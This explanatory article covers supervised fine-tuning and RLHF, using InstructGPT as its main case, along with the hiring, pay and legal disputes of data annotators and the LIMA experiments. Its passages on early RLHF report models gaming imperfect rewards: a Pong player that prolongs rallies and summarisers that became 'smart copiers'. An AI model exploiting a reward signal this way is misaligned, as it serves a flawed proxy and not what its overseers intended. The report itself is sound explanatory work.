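# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the weaknesses of their human labels

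## How a text predictor is trained into an assistant

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turn a language model, a program that predicts text, into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests. Both depend on paid human work. For SFT, people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. For RLHF, people compare answers from a model, and further training steers the model towards the kind they preferred. OpenAI combined the two methods in its InstructGPT models, which became the default for its business customers in January 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole procedure, from hiring the workers to the last training run, which makes InstructGPT a convenient example.

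### What a base model does

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here each x is a token and the bar means "given". To generate text, the computer draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting the model to give higher probability to the tokens that came next in that text. A model with only this training is called a base model. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the response.

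Training a model to predict text does not directly train it to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, the base model for OpenAI's InstructGPT, responded with four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution to a 6 year old. This is a reasonable prediction, because the prompt could easily come from a worksheet or a list of essay topics, where the next line is another item. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 continues the pattern as if the prompt were on a random webpage. InstructGPT's response to the same prompt began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

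Ouyang and colleagues give similar examples. When they asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When they asked what a list in some computer code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the question about the code roughly half the time. The model often has the ability to do what is asked, and a carefully written prompt can bring it out.

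OpenAI suggested that the later training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since that training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original run. The figures that Ouyang and colleagues give for the largest model support the claim about computing power. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, while SFT took 4.9 and RLHF took 60. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. If OpenAI's interpretation is right, the human labels supply little of the model's knowledge but strongly affect which of many possible continuations it writes.

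### The three stages

Companies pay annotators to write, rank or rate responses. OpenAI hired about 40. In the first stage, annotators write demonstrations, such as the answer a good assistant would give to the moon prompt, and SFT trains the base model to reproduce such answers. In the second stage, the model writes several responses to each prompt and annotators rank them. Researchers use the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is higher for responses annotators would probably prefer. In the third stage, the SFT model responds to new prompts, the reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the SFT model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Annotators label nothing in this stage. The reward model's scores replace their judgments, so any mistakes it learned from their rankings directly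 affect the training.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus any text the model has written so far, and the action is the next token.

Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so better prompting closes only some of the gap. Annotators even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. However, these judges were largely the same annotators whose labels had trained the model, so Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group that had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which rules out the possibility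 that the model had merely fitted the tastes of 40 individuals. But the second group came from the same contracting firms, so its agreement is weaker evidence of what other people would prefer.

### From simulated robots to general instructions

RLHF was used on simulated robots and Atari games before it was used on language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula that scores behaviour, such as the points in a video game, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let people supply the score indirectly. A person watched two clips of a robot or game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, and its scores were used to train the robot or game player. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an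 hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips. The method was attractive because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could never demonstrate, such as a one-legged robot's backflip.

In the same experiments, when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the player maximised that part.

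Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They treated GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, as a policy that picks one of 50,257 tokens at each step. For continuing a passage in a cheerful style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the new model's text to the original model's in well over 80% of cases. Summarising went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the researchers call "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Some annotators seem to have also checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. If so, their shortcut trained the models to copy.

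A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment on Reddit posts, with larger models and much closer contact with the annotators. People compared the models' summaries with the one each poster had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, and those of a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, 43% of the time. This is probably the clearest early evidence that comparisons can teach a model something that demonstrations do not. But the RLHF models also wrote longer summaries, and for the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explains about a third of the advantage over imitation.

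InstructGPT replaced the single task with whatever OpenAI's customers typed into a trial interface. Nearly half of these requests were for open-ended writing, and much of the rest was questions, brainstorming and chat. Within months, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic described a variant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They left out the demonstrations and relied on comparisons, apart from a preparatory step that they liken to simple prompting. The two methods can therefore be separated, although most descriptions present them as one pipeline.

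The approach caught on partly because it cost little and partly because the alignment tax, the loss of ability on other tasks when developers train a model to behave well, could be kept low. Ouyang and colleagues argue that developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax. Their own models at first got worse at reading comprehension and translation, but they recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third stage. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models worse on standard tests, while their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when tested without worked examples and did about as well as before when given them.

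Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback became the standard of comparison because it was inexpensive and brought visible gains with little loss of performance on other tasks. Most proposed alternatives also keep the outline of this pipeline and change one part, so the obvious control is the original version with human labels. AI feedback, for example, has a model make the comparisons instead of a person, and a verifiable reward replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known answer.

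### What "aligned" meant

Alignment broadly means making AI systems do what people want. The work on assistants used a narrower definition from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), in which an AI is aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it lacks. An honest one gives accurate information and is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It is also honest about its own abilities, and Askell and colleagues stress that this takes more than imitating the answers of a humble-sounding expert. A harmless assistant refuses to help with dangerous acts and does not insult or discriminate. Askell and colleagues chose the three words partly because they are easy to remember, and they acknowledge that the criteria are somewhat subjective and will conflict.

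Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict substantially. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model mainly on judgements of helpfulness and another mainly on judgements of harmlessness, and each did much worse than chance when tested on the other quality. A refusal, for example, is harmless but usually unhelpful. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when collecting training labels, but asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They couldn't check honesty directly, because that requires comparing what a model writes with what it believes, and nobody could read off a model's beliefs. They measured whether its statements were true instead.

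In practice, the three words meant whatever the annotators took them to mean. Bai and colleagues mostly let their workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions, so its researchers did some of the interpreting instead.

Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns GPT-3 to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values. The annotators were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, paid to follow OpenAI's instructions. The researchers wrote those instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and for much of the project they came off a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. The researchers do not claim that any of these people are the right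 source of preferences. They claim only to have shown that the technique can fit a model to a particular group for a particular use, and their evidence supports this.

### The two methods in 2026

Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF are now used alongside other training methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers RLHF next to models trained to reason, and pairs rewards from preferences with objectives that rely on a verifier. It is much harder to establish how laboratories divide the work between human labels, AI feedback and automatic checks, because their public statements could describe several arrangements.

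Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the kinds of text in the training corpus, so preferences still play a part. The entry does not specify whether they came from people, AI feedback or both. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic describes "substantial post-training" (its term for everything after the text-prediction stage) towards the values in a written constitution. This is a different target from the unguided judgement of crowd workers in 2022, but the description does not specify the training method. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on crowd workers directly after the one on training data, which suggests that paid people remain involved.

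OpenAI's wording is no more specific. In its summary of the training content of GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship, OpenAI lists "human-generated text" alongside public, partnership and synthetic data. That category would include demonstrations by annotators, but also many other kinds of text. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI credits better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning". The grader could be a reward model fitted to human comparisons, a language model applying written rules, or a program that runs tests.

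None of these statements includes the number of demonstrations or comparisons, or the share of training that uses them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues published the size of the annotation team, the number of prompts at each stage (about 13,000 for demonstrations, 33,000 for rankings and 31,000 for the final optimisation) and how often annotators agreed with one another (about 73%).

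## Hiring, paying and instructing the annotators

Large AI developers buy much of their annotation from other companies. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites SOMO, a Dutch centre that studies multinational companies, which counted almost 500 firms that collect or label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of them. Some vendors are outsourcing firms, such as Sama, which is based in San Francisco and employs people in Nairobi. Others, such as Scale AI's Outlier, are online platforms that sign up independent contractors and pay them for each task. Newer vendors such as Mercor find doctors, lawyers and other professionals for part-time projects.

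The choice of vendor affects the labels because it largely determines who applies and whether annotators can ask the researchers questions. OpenAI hired its InstructGPT annotators through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace. It kept the team to about 40 full-time annotators because a small group was easier to talk to.

### How OpenAI chose and trained its team

Ouyang and colleagues gave candidates for the InstructGPT team a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several model responses to the same prompt. The researchers had done the same exercises and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, and the researchers rated these demonstrations from 1 to 7. The test also asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt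 comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI used these answers to assemble a team with broad knowledge, because it could not legally hire by demographic group. The cutoffs were 75% agreement on the first two exercises and a demonstration score of 6, but the researchers applied them loosely and made the final choice by their own judgement.

Two parts of this test rewarded candidates for agreeing with OpenAI's researchers, so the team's later judgements partly reflect whom OpenAI selected, as well as what it told them afterwards. The test may not have made the labels more consistent. The second group of annotators, whom OpenAI hired only to check its results, took no screening test and agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened group did. However, OpenAI designed the test mainly to find people who would notice harmful text, and agreement between annotators doesn't measure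 that.

OpenAI's published information about the team's background comes from a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 people answered. About three quarters were under 35, and men and women were almost equally represented. Nearly 90% had a university degree, including 37% with a master's, but nobody had a doctorate. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each (about four people), followed by American at 17%. Ouyang and colleagues describe the group as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, which fits the survey only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asia.

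OpenAI trained the annotators it hired and gave them written instructions for each task. The instructions for the final evaluation define the three qualities OpenAI wanted and give examples. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask and doesn't, for example, assume that "football" means American football. A truthful response corrects a false premise. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, "It's not totally clear" is a bad answer, because she never went to jail.

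Much of the text concerns conflicts between these qualities. In most cases annotators should prefer the more truthful and harmless response, but they should choose the more helpful one if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or a loan application. OpenAI's rule of thumb for borderline cases was to pick the response you would rather receive from a customer assistant. This is sensible for a commercial product, but it meant that annotators judged responses by customer service standards even when the user wanted a poem or an argument.

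Annotators worked on a web page. They scored each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement, and then ranked all the responses. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. It told annotators to skip prompts they didn't understand or lacked the expertise to judge, although some used a translation service for simple prompts in languages they didn't speak. Annotators never saw the context in which a customer had written the prompt.

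OpenAI changed the instructions during the project as it corrected confusing passages and revised what it wanted to measure. For example, it first asked annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because they had to speculate too much about how somebody might use the text. Labels from the beginning and end of the project therefore reflect somewhat different rules.

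Some evidence suggests that the wording of annotators' instructions affects how the finished model behaves. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT responded that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges partly because they told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model then learned to score hedging highly. They did not test this explanation by collecting new labels under different instructions, and they write that the effect of different instructions and interfaces needs more study.

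OpenAI checked the annotators' abilities more thoroughly than their individual labels. To save money, it usually had only one person label each comparison. A second person's label would have revealed some careless mistakes and some reasonable disagreements.

Of the 19 people who answered the survey, nearly 90% agreed that their pay was fair and nobody disagreed. 79% strongly agreed that they were glad to have done the work, though about a third found it repetitive. This is some evidence that the team was content, but more than half of them didn't respond, and those who did were answering the organisation that paid them. The published results also leave out how much the annotators earned.

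### What the Kenyan workers did

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), the best-known report on the people behind ChatGPT, covers a different group of workers who did different work. The Time magazine investigation drew on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four Sama employees. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text, some with graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture. Around three dozen workers in Kenya read the passages and labelled them as sexual abuse, hate speech or violence.

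OpenAI used these labels to train a program that detects toxic text. It built the detector into ChatGPT as a filter on the model's responses, and told Time that the work also helped remove toxic material from training data. Workers were classifying text, and nothing in Perrigo's account has them ranking one response above another. Their labels are part of how ChatGPT became safer, but they are not the comparisons used in RLHF. (None of the InstructGPT annotators who gave a nationality was Kenyan, although fewer than half the team answered.)

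According to the documents and workers, Sama's staff took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits, team leaders and quality checks. Three workers recalled a target of 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, but Sama put it at 70. All four workers described lasting psychological harm and said that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said that licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

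Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words, which take most people about four minutes to read. If the workers are right that a shift could include 250 passages, they had just over two minutes for each and could not always have read the longest ones with care. If Sama's figure of 70 is right, they had nearly eight minutes for each, which was enough. Perrigo doesn't report how accurate the labels were, so his evidence doesn't show whether time pressure made them worse.

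### From cheap labour to paid expertise

Before people were hired to judge language models' answers, annotation mostly meant tagging videos, sorting photographs and transcribing audio. Venezuela became a major source of workers for these tasks. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI industry profits from catastrophe* (2022) reports that the country's economy collapsed just as demand for labelled data was growing, so many well-educated people with internet connections joined the annotation platforms. One of them, Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, had been studying for a career in the oil industry when she signed up with the vendor Appen.

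Julián Posada, who teaches American studies at Yale, has studied these workers for years. His *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers and on the instructions that platforms gave them. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay he published in the magazine Rest of World in November 2026. The essay follows Rogelio, a former computing teacher whose 13-year-old son discovered that the family could earn money by labelling pictures of cars and streets. The boy made 18 cents in a few hours, and Rogelio made just over $2 on his first day. In December 2020 a better task brought them $20 in a day. It disappeared a few weeks later, and their earnings fell below the $5 a week that one platform, Hive, required before paying out.

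By 2026 the same industry was recruiting cardiologists. Outlier advertised for doctors to invent difficult heart cases, review AI-written reports and rank a model's responses. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* cites Bloomberg's finding that recruiters offered a civil rights lawyer up to $400 an hour, a specialist in condensed matter physics $170 and a software engineer up to $120. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform. As models improve, laypeople find it harder to tell which of two answers about a heart condition is better, so developers have good reason to hire experts.

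Pay figures for general work are also specific to a time and a country. Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026) reports Posada's figure for Venezuela during the pandemic, when whole communities depended on data work. Dias (2026), who spent a year mapping the platforms in Brazil and elsewhere, gives an average for Brazil in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*.

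| Period | Country | Work | Pay per hour in US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 pandemic | Venezuela | Data labelling | As little as 0.50 | Democracy Now! |
| 2021–22 | Kenya | Labelling toxic text | 1.32 to 2.00 after tax (Sama: 1.46 to 3.74) | Perrigo |
| Reported in 2026 | Brazil | Small online tasks | Under 2 on average | Dias |
| 2026 | Philippines | Outlier, work in Tagalog | Up to 7.50, advertised | Infobae |
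| 2026 | Tanzania | Outlier, work in Swahili | Up to 12.50, advertised | Infobae |
| 2026 | United States | Outlier, doctors evaluating responses | Up to 180, advertised | Infobae |

The last three rows give the most that Outlier offered, and actual earnings may be well below that. They also mix the effects of country and occupation. Cook, in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, says that the American doctor and the Tagalog speaker do the same work, but one advertisement is for a physician's judgement and the other is for work in a language. The researcher Milagros Miceli, quoted in RESET's *“Magic” AI Is Exploiting Data Labour in the Global South*, gives a fairer comparison. She puts data workers' pay at up to $2 an hour in Kenya and $1.70 in Argentina, but starting at $18 in the United States. On her figures, location alone accounts for roughly a tenfold difference.

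The platforms have always employed educated people. Rogelio was a teacher, and most of the InstructGPT respondents had degrees. The platforms have now started to pay some of these people for their knowledge.

Higher pay hasn't brought much more security. Outlier's terms allow it to withhold payment during an investigation and to close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. Posada found the same wording in the 2021 terms of Remotasks, the Scale AI platform that Rogelio used. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* follows a communications specialist, whom it calls Victoria, who passed an interview with an AI avatar and joined a project for a leading laboratory. Soon afterwards the client sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers on the project tripled, so they had to compete for tasks. Posada also cites the journalist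 Josh Dzieza, who spoke to more than 30 platform workers, almost all of whom described much the same experience. A designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until her project ended, and days later it reappeared under another name at $16.

People with a grievance are probably more willing to talk to a journalist, so these accounts don't show how common such treatment is. Some professionals are satisfied. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who earns as much from 20 hours a week of writing tasks for Mercor as from 40 hours with real families. Her team of 40 writes requests based on invented cases, such as a developmental history for a pupil who needs special support, and a separate team reviews the model's responses.

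### Lawsuits over pay

Two cases in the United States depend on whether annotators are employees or independent contractors. Employees are entitled to protections such as a minimum wage and overtime pay, which contractors generally lack. Infobae reports where both cases stood in mid-November 2026.

In *McKinney v. Scale AI*, a case in the San Francisco Superior Court, workers claimed unpaid wages and expenses. Scale AI, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem, the recruitment firm HireArt and several executives agreed to pay $12.5 million to end the claims. They deny breaking the law and maintain that the workers were independent contractors, and the settlement contains no finding that Scale AI underpaid anyone. The judge gave preliminary approval and reserved 30 October for the final hearing, but had issued no final ruling by 17 November. Up to $4.2 million of the total may go to lawyers' fees, and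 administrative costs will reduce it further.

The case against Mercor, *White v. Mercor* in Texas, is at an earlier stage. The complaint alleges that Mercor wrongly treats its experts, more than 30,000 by the company's count, as contractors. It also alleges that Mercor sets their rates, controls their hours, watches their screens with a program called Insightful and has deducted hours before paying them. Mercor asked the court to send the dispute to individual arbitration, where each worker would have to bring a claim separately and in private. The court ruled on that request and on a motion to dismiss on 12 November, but the text of the ruling was not public four days later. Mercor's clients OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are not parties to the case.

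Workers elsewhere may have less legal protection. AFP has reported that Kenya, like many countries, has no law regulating data annotation. The 800-member Data Labelers Association there has instead drawn up a code of conduct for the large platforms. Jobs at outsourcing firms can also be insecure. Arends reports that one such firm, Sama, announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi in April 2026 after Meta ended its contract. One worker who lost her job said that Meta's software had recorded everything from her productivity to her bathroom breaks.

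### Whether poor conditions produce poor labels

It is easy to see why they might. An annotator who earns a fixed price per task has an hourly wage of

hourly wage = price per task × 60 ÷ minutes per task

At $3 a task, an annotator who spends ten minutes on each earns $18 an hour, while one who spends twenty minutes because she checks the facts earns $9, unless the vendor detects and rewards the extra care. A strict time limit is harsher still, because she may earn nothing for a task that runs over. If a platform can close accounts without giving a reason, annotators who fear removal could choose the label a reviewer is likely to expect over their own opinion, and RLHF would then train the model on their guesses about the reviewer.

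Experiments on online workers support only part of this reasoning. In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts varied the pay for simple tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. People who were paid more did more work, but not better work. In a word puzzle, however, paying for each completed puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word found. If the same holds for ranking responses, raising a low piece rate would be fairer to annotators but might not improve their labels, while changing what the platform pays for could. But a word puzzle has right answers, so these results may not apply to judging whether a reply to a distressed user is harmless.

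The closest example in language-model training is OpenAI's "smart copiers", summarising models that may have learned to copy because annotators took a shortcut. The example doesn't show that pay or time limits caused the shortcut. The next summarising project went better, but OpenAI had both changed the size of the models and worked more closely with annotators, so nobody can tell how much the closer contact helped.

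It probably helps if annotators can ask questions, as InstructGPT's could in their chat room. In one of the documents that Perrigo obtained, a Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence, because it was unclear whether a character had consented. The document contains no reply. Without an answer, each worker probably has to invent a rule, and the rules may differ. High turnover probably makes this worse, since people who have learned how to handle such cases leave.

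Researchers could test directly whether working conditions affect models by collecting the same comparisons twice, once under tight limits and piece rates and once with secure hourly pay, and training a model on each set. No one seems to have published such an experiment. There is good evidence of low pay, withheld payments and sudden removal, particularly where journalists have seen payslips and contract terms. The evidence that these conditions make models worse is weak, but the case for treating annotators better doesn't depend on it.

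### Annotators who use chatbots

An annotator who has to write text quickly can ask a chatbot to write it. For a 2023 paper, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to detect pasted text and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

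The sample was small, and chatbots are unusually well suited to summarising short texts. But a later experiment by a larger team, including the same three researchers, found a similar rate of around 30% when workers were not told whether they could use a chatbot. Asking workers not to use one and making it inconvenient, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. The summaries written with a chatbot were of high quality but resembled one another. A vendor that checks only for quality could accept them, and might even reward the workers who submitted them.

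For supervised fine-tuning, this would mean that a developer pays for human demonstrations and gets another model's writing, with that model's habits and mistakes. For RLHF, an annotator could paste both responses into a chatbot and submit its choice. The developer would then collect AI feedback without knowing it, at the price of human labels. Neither experiment measured how often this happens in the laboratories' own projects, where annotators are usually screened more carefully, and both concerned writing, not ranking. Screen monitoring of the kind alleged in the Mercor case is one way to prevent it, but it can also be the measure that workers find most intrusive.

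### What human data costs, and what developers disclose

Ouyang and colleagues say only that collecting InstructGPT's data and training on it cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. The contracts for the Kenyan work totalled about $200,000, which would pay for about 16,000 hours of labelling at $12.50 an hour.

Expert labels are much more expensive. If ranking a set of responses takes five minutes, it costs about a dollar at the $12.50 hourly rate, while a doctor at $180 an hour costs $15 before the platform adds its charge. Asking three doctors to rank the same responses costs $45. Developers therefore have a stronger financial reason to rely on a single opinion in specialist subjects, where it is hardest for them to check.

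Vendors' revenues give a rough idea of total spending. AI for Social Impact's *Data Workers* reports that Surge AI, which supplies the large laboratories, had revenue of over $1.2 billion in 2024. Handshake AI, which opened in June 2025 and recruits students and graduates, reached annualised revenue of nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January 2026. These sums include the vendors' margins and many kinds of data, so they cannot be used to calculate a price per comparison, but they strongly suggest that developers still buy human judgement.

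Public information about the people who supply the data has not grown with the spending. Dias cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, as finding that large companies usually don't name their data vendors. Perrigo noted in 2023 that OpenAI did not name the outsourcing firms it worked with. Workers often don't know who the client is because platforms list projects under nicknames. Many workers must also sign agreements not to discuss the work.

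This secrecy makes the complaints about annotation hard to confirm or dismiss. A researcher who wants to know whether tight time limits affected a particular model would need to know which vendor supplied the labels, how it paid the annotators, what instructions they received and how many people labeled each item. Ouyang and colleagues named their vendors, published much of their instructions and reported that most comparisons had a single label.

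## Fine-tuning on written demonstrations

OpenAI's annotators began their work on InstructGPT by writing demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning continues training a base model to predict the next token, but on text like this. Only the text changes, so what the model learns depends mostly on which prompts the developer chooses and how people answer them.

### From prompts to a trained model

A developer first needs prompts that resemble users' requests. OpenAI had few at the start, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so it asked annotators to invent them. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, and others were based on uses that customers had described when they applied for access. Annotators also wrote instructions with several worked examples, such as tweets labelled by sentiment. OpenAI turned each instruction into several training items by using a different example as the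 question each time and leaving the others in the prompt. It released the first model trained this way to customers in early 2021, and their requests then supplied more prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues report 12,725 prompts in the SFT training set, 11,295 from annotators and 1,430 from customers. Many prompts share an instruction, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. The demonstrations were short. Half of the responses to annotators' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, about a sentence, and half of those to customers' prompts had 39 or fewer.

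OpenAI also filtered the prompts. It removed personal information from the training set, dropped prompts that began with the same long passage as another prompt, and kept at most about 200 from each customer. It put all of a customer's prompts in either the training set or the validation set, the examples held back to test the model. Otherwise, the model could have done well on the test simply because it had trained on nearly identical prompts.

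Developers join each prompt to its demonstration, and the model predicts the combined text token by token. They usually score only its predictions of the response, because they want the model to answer users' questions, not write them. Each of these predictions is still based on the prompt.

### The loss

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. In SFT it is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrated tokens:

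L = −(1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the demonstration, and T is the number of tokens. Suppose a demonstration has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, and the loss is the average of these, about 0.84. A loss of 0 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1.

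Raising the second probability from 0.2 to 0.4 would cut the loss to 0.61. Raising the third from 0.8 to 0.9 would cut it by only 0.04. Training therefore changes the model most where the annotator wrote something to which the model gave a low probability, whether that was a better answer, an unfamiliar fact or a personal turn of phrase.

The formula also trains the model to predict each token from the annotator's earlier tokens, even where the model would have written something else. In use, the model has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, and SFT doesn't train it to do that.

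### When to stop training

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and usually use the loss on the validation set to choose which one to keep. When that loss starts to rise, the model is overfitting, or learning details of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. OpenAI's SFT models began to overfit after one epoch, a single pass through the training data, but OpenAI trained them for 16 epochs because people's ratings of the responses kept improving.

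Loss and perceived quality can diverge because the loss measures how much probability the model gives to the annotator's exact words. Suppose that early in training the model gives "Sure" and "Yes" a probability of 0.4 each as the start of a reply, and later gives "Sure" 0.9 and "Yes" 0.01. If a held-out demonstration starts with "Yes", the loss on that token rises from 0.9 to 4.6, but a reply that starts with "Sure" is just as good for the user. The loss also penalizes an error in a medicine's dose no more than an error in punctuation if the model gave the correct tokens the same probability. Longer training may even improve the replies users see, because the model samples its tokens at random, and odd continuations become rarer as it concentrates its probability on fewer options.

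In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw the same pattern in a different model. ChatGPT rated the model's responses higher as the model got worse at predicting held-out answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The researchers chose a checkpoint by hand, using 50 test prompts.

OpenAI chose its final SFT models by their reward-model scores, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. Human comparisons therefore influenced the choice of the SFT model used as InstructGPT's baseline, so tests against it probably understate what comparisons add. OpenAI started RLHF from a separate SFT model, trained for only two epochs with 10% of the kind of text originally used to train GPT-3 mixed in.

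### A thousand good examples

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only teaches it what style and format to use. If this "superficial alignment hypothesis" is right, a small number of demonstrations should be enough.

The researchers trained LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 examples. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves and took most of the others from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories. To be included, a Stack Exchange answer needed at least ten net votes and between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and it could not use the first person.

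Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They judged its response at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4, whose response they preferred in the other 57% of cases. LIMA did impressively for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, but it did not match the best model of 2023. The researchers had also written 230 of the test prompts. Different people wrote the training prompts, but Zhou and colleagues admit that the two groups had talked a good deal beforehand.

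Experiments on a smaller model tested quality and quantity separately. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtering for quality raised ChatGPT's rating of the responses by about half a point on a six-point scale. Using sixteen times as much filtered data brought no further improvement. The extra examples all came from the same site, so this experiment shows only that adding similar examples stops helping. The researchers also found writing good examples so laborious that they doubted the approach would scale.

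Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews token-by-token comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions, and agrees that much of the difference lies in a small set of stylistic tokens. But its own experiments suggest that the ability to reason through a problem is less superficial. LIMA's result is therefore better evidence about chat and advice than about the reasoning models that developers now sell.

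### Breadth of prompts

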